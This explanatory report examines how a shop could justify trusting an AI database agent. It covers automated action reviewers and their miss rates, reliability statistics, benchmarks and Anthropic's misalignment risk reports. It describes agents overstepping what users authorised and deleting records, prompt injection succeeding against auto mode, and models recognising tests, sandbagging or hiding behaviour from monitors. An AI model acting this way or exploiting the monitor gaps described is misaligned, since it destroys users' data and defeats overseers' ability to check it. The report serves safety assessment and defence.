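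Claude Code's reviewer, auto mode, works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. First, a fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again with step-by-step reasoning. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. The reviewer also doesn't receive the tools' output, so if the agent names a job to cancel, the reviewer cannot tell whether the name came from a query or the agent made it up.

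OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

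In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files. The user's general aim was clear, but the things the agent must not touch closely resembled the things it was supposed to change.

| Reviewer and source | Dangerous cases in the test | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
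|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, original version (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Auto mode, original version (Anthropic) | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | as above |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | 91 reviewed actions on things the user had not authorised | 70.3% | 31.9% of 69 |
| Auto mode, August 2026 (Anthropic) | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | not given |
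| Auto mode, after improvements (Anthropic) | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% | not given |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |

The miss rates range from under 6% to 70%, probably mostly because the cases differ in difficulty. An upload of passwords to an unknown address is fairly easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell that the user meant one stale job and not the one next to it. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had correctly seen the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. So the reviewer is weakest at judging what the user agreed to, which is what the shop would want it for.

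Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. The 17% is also imprecise. It comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The shop's request to "remove the old order tables" resembles Ji and colleagues' requests more than it resembles everyday programming. Clearer wording may not solve the problem, since the miss rate was still 80.8% across all actions when the request was an explicit command.

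That last figure includes actions that the reviewer never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without review because people can review the edits through version control. In Ji and colleagues' tests, 36.8% of all actions that changed something skipped review this way, which raised the overall miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%. An automated reviewer therefore depends on complete coverage, as a rule-based gate does.

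Lowering the miss rate usually means more false alarms. Anthropic's fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. That would be intolerable for a programmer who runs hundreds of commands a day, but a shop with four migrations a day would see an unnecessary block only every few days and could well choose the stricter setting.

Showing a reviewer the effects of a command can reduce both missed harms and false alarms. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy with no network connection and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, and on 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without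 the report, the reviewer let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

On a separate set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm under Caper, against 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no reviewer. The agent did not attempt something dangerous in every task, so these percentages are not miss rates. Caper reviews only shell commands, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapts to the system. The shop could apply the same idea by running each migration on a fresh copy of its database. The copy would lack the latest orders, so the shop would still need to check the live tables just before the change.

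Data from real use also give some support to automated review. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A measured miss rate of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, a true success rate of about 4% could still produce no successes in 72. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, while attackers can try something new. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful attacks on one of those models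 in small samples, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of automated reviewer to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Guarantees and rates in the shop's case

If the gate is sound, the shop can claim, without giving a percentage, that the migration tool never deletes an order whose recorded retention period has not ended. The evidence would be the gate's code and tests, the list of permissions showing that there is no other way to delete an order, and the transaction that joins the check to the deletion. The claim has to say "recorded" because the tool could still delete an order too early if its date in the database were wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the deployment with the gate, so it does not cover an urgent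 migration for which an engineer bypasses the gate.

For an automated or human reviewer, the shop can claim only a rate, such as "the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions." That claim is usable only if the shop also states which version of the reviewer it tested, what information the reviewer received, which kinds of mistake the test covered and how many cases it included.

The miss rate assumed for the reviewer makes a large difference to the rest of the case. At the illustrative error rate used earlier, the agent would wrongly destroy records about three times a year, and the shop could meet its target only if no more than 1 restore in 58 failed. If the mistakes a reviewer misses are no harder to restore than the others, a miss rate of 11% would raise that limit to about 1 in 6. Ji and colleagues' 70.3% would raise it only to about 1 in 41, so the backups would need to be almost as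 reliable as they would without a reviewer. None of the published tests used the shop's own migrations, so the shop cannot choose between these figures until it has measured the reviewer's miss rate on those migrations.

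## What tests and operating records can show

Permissions and gates determine what the agent can do, but the shop can learn how often the agent goes wrong only by counting its failures. It can count them in trial migrations on copies of the database or in a record of live work. In either case, the best possible result is a long run of tasks without a loss, and the shop has to work out how much it can conclude from that run.

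### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one task ends in a permanent loss of customer records. Assume that p is the same for every task and that no task influences another. The probability that n tasks all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, the shop looks for the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
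3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3.
4. Therefore p ≈ 3/n.

After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but a clean record of this length can't show whether it is.

The shop's target is 0.05 losses a year, or about 7 losses per 10 million tasks. To bring the bound down to that level, it needs about 4.4 million tasks without a loss, which would take 60 years at 200 tasks a day. A busier agent would take just as long (3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 years), because it would finish tasks faster but would need a proportionally lower risk per task to meet the same yearly target. After one year without a loss, the shop could claim only that losses occur no more than three times a year.

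A single loss moves the goal much further away:

| Permanent losses observed | 95% upper bound | Tasks needed to support the target | Years at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4.4 million | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6.9 million | 95 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 9.2 million | 126 |

Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep a failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count, which assumes that the fix worked. If the shop's loss came in the second year, the count would finish in year 95 if the shop kept the loss in it and in year 62 if the shop restarted it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces Littlewood and Wright's figures. For a claim that 4,602 clean demands would have supported, one failure raises the total to 9,229.

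### Two results from 1993

Engineers ran into this limit long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software whose probability of failure over a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. They assumed a constant probability of failure for every input, so a single copy that just met the requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait would still be 114 years.

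Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested on them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs about 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They expected this exception to help little, because real-time systems seldom receive inputs so slowly and somebody has to check every answer.

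The shop's database agent performs only 1,460 tasks a year that can destroy records, provided that the permissions hold. The target allows a loss in about 1 in 29,000 of these tasks, so the shop would need about 88,000 trials of them without a loss. If each trial took 20 minutes on one of 100 database copies (both figures are illustrative), the trials would take about 12 days. The harder part would be finding 88,000 different migrations that resemble what the shop's developers will ask for, sixty times as many as they request in a year, and checking the result of each.

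Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what an observer can predict from a record without failures. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of a further period t without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that had run for five years without failure would therefore have an even chance of failing in the next five. An observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours can conclude that its median time to the next failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed this before testing.

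Correcting mistakes as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. A team that adds a line to the agent's prompt after each mistake should probably expect diminishing returns too, and each new line could also cause a new mistake.

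Their most practical suggestion was to design systems that don't depend on such extreme reliability from the software. They cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, which allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. The shop could likewise use its tests to support only a modest claim, for example that the agent wrongly destroys records in no more than 1 in 500 of the dangerous tasks. That would require about 1,500 trials without a failure, and backups and gates would have to provide the rest of the protection.

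### Adding earlier grounds for confidence

The shop already has grounds for an opinion, because its engineers have inspected the permissions, tested the gate and practised restores. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such grounds with a failure-free record.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that specifies how likely each possible failure rate is before any data arrive. Hardly anyone could justify a prior in that much detail. The conservative version needs only a few statements, such as "we are 90% confident that the agent loses records at most once in 200 years". It gives the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those statements.

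Even a small remaining doubt about a system's safety tends to dominate the estimate of its risk. In an example Strigini (2025) gave at a workshop, if 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident in at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights, a passenger on a new type accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the worse 10%. Prior assessments sometimes fail badly, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

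For the shop, suppose the engineers are 90% confident in the once-in-200-years claim, which is ten times stricter than the target. The least favourable assumption places the other 10% just above the target, at once in 20 years, because a clean record is worst at exposing a rate so close to the acceptable one. The odds that the target is met start at 9 to 1. After t clean years they are:

9 × e^((0.05 − 0.005) × t)

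To be 95% confident, the shop needs odds of 19 to 1, which the formula gives after about 17 years, far less than the 60 years the rule of three requires. The two 95% figures don't mean quite the same thing, because this one describes a degree of belief.

The shop might care instead about the expected number of losses in the coming year. The least favourable prior then changes, because a rate just above the target would do little harm. After one clean year, the least favourable prior places the remaining doubt at a rate of about one loss a year, which is harmful but could easily have produced no losses in that year. Salako and Muhammad make the general point that no single prior is conservative for every claim. The next table gives the results for three illustrative starting levels of confidence.

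| Initial confidence in at most one loss in 200 years | Clean years until 95% confident of the target | Clean years until the expected rate meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 6 |
| 80% | 35 | 2 |
| 90% | 17 | 1 |

The encouraging figures in the last column depend mostly on the initial confidence, so a reviewer should spend most of the time on it. The shop would have to justify 90% from the database's refusals, the restore drills and similar evidence. It may not use the same clean record both to form the prior and to update it. The initial confidence must also be that the agent meets a stricter standard than the target. If the engineers were 90% confident only that the agent met the target, the least favourable prior would leave them at 90% however long the record grew.

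Without good prior grounds for trusting a system, cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands required. In the example that needed 4,602, Littlewood and Wright had used a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad replaced that prior with three statements consistent with it and took the worst case those statements allowed, which raised the requirement to 46,861. They also found that, under some starting statements, no failure-free record after a single failure is long enough to support the claim.

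The prior belief that the software has no faults at all is a separate case. If that is a real possibility, a clean record can push confidence towards certainty. This belief is reasonable for a stored procedure that deletes abandoned carts, because someone can read the whole procedure, but it is hard to imagine what would justify it for a language model.

### Repeated and related tasks

All these calculations assume that tasks are independent, but an agent's tasks are not, because the same prompt governs all of them. A misleading sentence in that prompt can cause the same mistake a hundred times. Repeating a test may also add little information if the agent tends to respond to the same situation in the same way.

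A standard correction from survey statistics accounts for the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario. If each scenario is run m times and the results have a correlation of r, the m runs provide as much evidence as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent runs. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, 100 runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. A team that ran 1,000 scenarios 100 times each without a failure could therefore claim an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 370, not the 1 in 33,000 that 100,000 independent runs would support.

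*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that tests are independent. In its model, one failure can make the next more likely, and the assessor has a 5% suspicion that successes and failures cluster. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. An endless series of successes could come from excellent software, but it could also come from tests that are too easy or a checking program that cannot detect failures. In the extreme case, a system that fails on slightly more than 1 in 10,000 demands could have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there were.

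The shop can reduce these suspicions by varying the tables, requests and starting conditions, and by planting known faults to see whether its checker catches them. How to calculate a sound bound from an agent's related runs is still an open problem, according to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*.

### Tasks unlike those in the record

An agent's failure rate depends on its operational profile, meaning the kinds of task and condition it meets and how often it meets each. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

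The rarest tasks may also be the most dangerous. If the shop reorganises the table that links orders to payments twice a year, only two of the 73,000 successes in a clean year come from this task. Two successes out of two are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 78%. The shop should report the record separately for each kind of task, and either test the rare ones far more often than they occur or leave them to a person.

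*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving an old record partial credit when the profile changes, whereas people tend either to keep the record in full or to throw it away. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. Hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving against 14% in winter, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's worst-case calculation, 1,000 clean winter scenarios then count as only about 120 clean summer ones, even though the change probably makes driving safer. A shop that moves from adding columns to splitting tables is taking on riskier work, so it has no grounds for even this much credit.

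Operating records can't predict attacks, because an attacker chooses the inputs. If 50,000 customer notes contained no injected instructions, they provide no evidence of how the agent would respond to one. Once somebody finds a wording that works, they can use it every day, so the past frequency of attacks is irrelevant. The shop can measure how often the agent resists a given set of attacks, but it can't turn that into a yearly rate of successful attacks without guessing how many attackers will try and how good they will be. Claims about attackers should rest on permissions and gates as far as possible. Tests can also mislead when there is no attacker, since a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

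### Changed agents and unnoticed damage

The count also assumes that the shop is still running the same agent. A new model version, prompt or tool may change p, and the shop can't build a 60-year record if the supplier replaces the model every few months. Even strong reasons to think a new version is better may not shorten the record it needs by much. In one case from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a self-driving car had covered 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor was 80% confident that the next version was safer. The new version still needed another 69 million miles without a fatality to support a claim that it was 100 times safer than human drivers.

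Finally, a clean record shows only that nobody noticed any damage. If the shop detects half of all permanent losses, zero detected losses bound only that half, so the bound on the total doubles to 6/n and the 60 years become 120. Delayed detection has a similar effect. If accountants discover missing orders only when they close the year's books, the most recent months can't yet count as clean.

The number of runs flagged for problems can depend heavily on how testers score them. In the 456 recorded runs of a phone company's agent that Huang studied, the benchmark's scoring failed 231. A program that compared each whole run with some of the company's rules, together with two other checkers, raised the number of flagged runs to 407. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but a team that relied on the benchmark's score alone would not have investigated any of the 176 additional runs.

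Logs should also record the kind of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records only "failure", an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be careful. The shop's log should therefore record needless refusals and wrongful deletions separately.

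The paper also notes that an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. When a gate or an administrator blocks one of the agent's commands, the shop should later run that command on a copy of the system to find out whether it would have done harm. Otherwise it can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the block was unnecessary.

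### What a benchmark score means for one deployment

Public benchmarks give the shop results it could not easily produce itself, though results for agents vary widely. Kaya and colleagues summarise SABER, which scores coding agents on the state in which they leave the workspace. Every model tested on it had a harmful-action rate above 54%, and the rate differed little between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. By contrast, every model in the AgentDojo comparison mentioned earlier resisted all the injection attacks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* reports that none of 16 popular agents had a safety score above 60% on an earlier benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. The agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% for the safety of what they did.

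None of these figures is a failure rate for a deployment, because people who build safety benchmarks deliberately fill them with hazards. To convert a score into a rate, the shop would have to know how often its own tasks contain similar hazards. If, for illustration, 1 in 10,000 did, its 73,000 tasks a year would include about seven hazardous ones, and a 54% rate would imply about four harmful actions. If 1 in 100 did, it would imply nearly 400. The shop would also need to know how many of those actions its permissions would refuse and how many it could reverse, which depends on its own database rather than the benchmark.

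The benchmark closest to the shop's work is DBA-Bench. According to Kaya and colleagues, it tests leading models and database agents on 106 PostgreSQL fault scenarios, running each scenario once and penalising unsafe behaviour. Even if a model caused no damage in any of them, the upper bound on its rate of destructive mistakes would be 2.8%. At that rate, the shop's 1,460 dangerous tasks a year could produce up to about 41 such mistakes. A perfect score would help, but almost all the support for the shop's claim would still have to come from other evidence.

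Benchmarks are better at undermining a safety claim than at supporting one. If a model deletes data it should have kept in several scenarios, the shop can't argue that the model would never do so, and it can add those scenarios to its own tests. The SABER results also make it hard to argue that using a larger model will be enough to solve the problem. A low failure rate on another benchmark is weaker evidence of safety, because that benchmark may have become too easy or may omit the shop's most dangerous tasks.

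### Estimating failures rarer than one in n

A failure rarer than about 1 in n will probably not appear in n ordinary runs. Testers can sometimes detect rarer failures by making the conditions that lead to them more common. The simplest way is to start every trial in a dangerous situation, then multiply the failure rate by how often that situation arises in real use. If the agent destroys records in 1% of trials that begin with a half-finished migration, and 1 in 200 real migrations stops halfway, the probability of losing records this way is 1 in 20,000 per migration. Salako and Muhammad mention more elaborate versions, such as importance sampling, in the testing of self-driving cars.

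Another method splits the rare event into stages, each fairly common once the one before it has happened. Huang includes it among the ways to assess agents and describes a version that uses a learned score to mark how close a run is to failure. For the shop, with illustrative figures, it might work like this:

1. Engineers run 1,000 migrations. In 50 of them the agent loses track of which table holds the complete orders, and the engineers save the state of each.
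2. They restart from those saved states 1,000 times in all. In 40 restarts the agent prepares to delete the only complete table.
3. They save those 40 states and restart another 1,000 times. In 50 restarts the agent goes ahead despite its last check of the row counts.

The estimate from 3,000 runs is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. If 3,000 ordinary runs had produced no failures, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

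The method gets below 1/n because it adds the assumption that losses occur through these stages. An agent that understood the tables but typed the wrong name in its first command would cause the same loss without passing through any of the stages, and the estimate would not include that loss. Restarts from the same saved state must also be able to turn out differently. If the agent almost always makes the same choice, the 1,000 restarts in the second step give little more information than 50 would, and the 40 dangerous ones may all come from two of the original runs. The estimate would then be very uncertain, even if the calculation made it look precise.

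Splitting and similar methods therefore work best for a failure whose route the hazard analysis has already identified. The shop could use them to estimate how likely the agent is to delete the old table before the copy is complete. They can't estimate the chance of losing records in a way nobody has thought of. The ordinary count does include such losses, but it can't show that their probability is below about 3/n.

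### Staged rollout as evidence

Since no feasible test can support the full claim in advance, the shop could let the agent's responsibilities grow with its record. Aviation works somewhat like this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares the roughly 1,000 test flights an airliner might make before certification with the more than 62 million flights by the Airbus A320 series. The tests could never justify confidence in a lifetime of service. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the next six months with a few aircraft. If those months go well, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

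*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this practice into a method. The operator limits each stage so that the risk is acceptable given the evidence so far. Safe operation during that stage then adds evidence to support a larger one.

After 1,500 clean trials on copies, the shop could let the agent carry out 150 live migrations. If the trials resemble the live work, the 1993 formula for an observer with no prior opinion gives the agent a 91% chance of completing those migrations without destroying anything it should have kept. The next stage could be 165 migrations, with each stage a tenth as long as the record so far. This keeps the risk of every stage at about 9%, but the risks add up, and the same formula gives the agent less than a 2% chance of reaching 88,000 clean migrations. Unless the shop has other good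 grounds for confidence, it should expect a mistake at some point and make sure it can reverse the mistake.

The agent could start by migrating small tables that the shop can restore in minutes, while an administrator approves each step. A clean record from this stage wouldn't show that the agent can work alone on the orders table, because these migrations are easy and the administrator may have caught the agent's mistakes. The shop should log every proposal that the administrator corrected and count any that would have caused harm as the agent's failures.

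Mistakes that the shop catches and reverses are useful evidence because they are much more common than permanent losses. At the rate assumed earlier, the agent would wrongly destroy records about three times a year, so two or three years of operation would give a rough measurement of its error rate. The shop would learn almost nothing in that time from permanent losses, which would happen once in 20 years. Before each stage begins, the shop should write down how many reversed mistakes would stop the rollout, since it will be tempted to explain each one away afterwards.

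A supplier with 1,000 similar shops could collect 60 years of operation in 22 days. This is the only realistic way to observe failures as rare as the shop's target allows, but it exposes 1,000 businesses to the same untested agent at once, and many kinds of damage take longer than three weeks to notice. The pooled figure is also an average, so it may hide problems at a shop with unusual tables or careless permissions. A large fleet can have an impressive record even if all its systems share a fault. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

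## Arguments that the model itself will behave

Clean trials support the shop's claim only if the agent behaves in live work as it did in the trials. That depends on the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act when it could act otherwise. Tight permissions reduce the shop's reliance on these dispositions but don't eliminate it. During a migration the agent can change live tables, and neither the database nor a gate can always distinguish good changes from bad ones. For that work, the shop needs to argue that the agent won't cause serious harm even though it could, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument.

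The shop rents the model and knows little about its training, so it would have to take most of this argument from the supplier. The fullest published attempt is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. Its most relevant part here covers misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue something other than what its developers and users want.

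### The structure of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic considers a model that has powerful access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, and uses it in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight pathways:

- doing deliberately weak work across safety research
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- planting weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use
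- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying itself to outside computers and running there unsupervised
- keeping an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

None of these pathways covers an agent that empties the shop's orders table, so the shop cannot simply cite the conclusion. It can still learn from how Anthropic builds the argument.

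Anthropic separates misalignment that it has already observed from misalignment that may exist unnoticed. It divides the unnoticed kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the expected harm is roughly a product:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that the safeguards fail

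| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would it cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it? | Would the safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Unlikely (Claim 2) | Unlikely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat unlikely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm overall (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Unlikely (Claim 5) |

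The first row matters most to the shop. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but it thinks they were trying too hard to complete their tasks and had no aims of their own. That is a fair reason to expect no catastrophe, but it does little to reassure the shop, because a model with no aim beyond finishing a migration may still delete the only complete copy of the orders. Behaviour that counts as low risk in Anthropic's report can therefore be the main danger in the shop's safety case.

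Claim 5 treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where the company monitors its models, monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then limit the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 30% chance of noticing any single attempt. If the model makes ten attempts and the chances are independent, the company's chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one attempt is enough to do the damage, the chance stays at 30%. The argument therefore suits slow sabotage much better than a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took a single call.

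Claims 7 and 8 cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that people are unlikely to cause misalignment deliberately. The support for Claim 7 is mostly that Anthropic thought hard and found no other pathways, so, like any list of hazards, this one may be incomplete.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) connects the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

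### When missing evidence counts

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. Claim 1 does not appear in the table, but much of the table depends on it. Anthropic has seen no covert misalignment in its current models (Claim 2). It saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models with similar training (Claim 3.1), and its alignment assessment found none in the new ones (Claim 3.4). In each case, Anthropic treats the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that the models do not misbehave.

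That inference can be perfectly sound. If a program compares every row after a migration and finds no missing orders, the shop has good reason to believe that none are missing. If nobody compared anything, the lack of complaints means little. Let d be the probability that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment if it existed, and assume that a well-behaved model never causes a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing:

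odds of misalignment = earlier odds × (1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier probability was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The probability falls to about 1% if d is 90%, but only to about 8% if d is 20%. If d is zero, the search doesn't change it. Claim 1 is in effect an argument that d is high.

Adding more tests helps only if a misaligned model that could hide its misalignment on one test might fail another. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, and a 30% chance that a misaligned model could hide from every test. Then no number of clean results can bring the probability of misalignment below about 3%.

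Claim 1 is also hard to establish, because a model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately fail the tests for them. One way to address this is to watch for gradual change. If the ability to hide develops slowly, testers should catch some model hiding things clumsily before a later model does it well. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken this approach.

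Testers can also estimate d by training a model to misbehave and checking whether auditors detect it. Anthropic has trained such models and argues that their misbehaviour was not subtle (Claim 3.2). However, deliberately trained misbehaviour may be cruder than the kind that arises by accident. Anthropic also became less confident in this part of the argument after OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company in July 2026.

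Later models make Claim 1 harder to defend. In its published test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic also reports that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance and no long-term strategic deception. The monitoring result is less reassuring given those capabilities, because a model that is better at hiding its behavior would leave less for monitors to find.

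### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

Anthropic published its first argument of this kind in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The pilot could give strong reassurance only about harms that require a long series of actions, performed reliably and without detection (Anthropic, 2025). It therefore gave less reassurance about simpler harms, such as an agent emptying a database table.

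When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (d). METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there were others, and it thought the model might have recognised the tests. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence against frequent and visible failures, but it is only weak evidence about rare or hidden ones.

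In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different part of Anthropic's work, finding that the section on automated AI research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The August argument received a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples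 missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This argument is hard to reuse for a database agent because it relies partly on the model's limited capability. Current models may be unable to corrupt a government's decisions without anyone noticing, but any of them can drop a table. A company deploying a database agent would have to rely on alignment training and detection methods, the parts of the argument that METR found inadequate.

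Limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate how safe it is in use. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could also deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging), for example to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it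 faces.

If the agent can recognise trials, the shop's figures could be much weaker than they look. With 1,500 clean trial migrations, the shop could claim that the agent wrongly destroys records in no more than 1 in 500. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent recognises 80% of the trials and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about live work, so the bound weakens to 1 in 100. If the agent recognises every trial, the trials provide no bound. The shop doesn't know the true share, and it can't find out by searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

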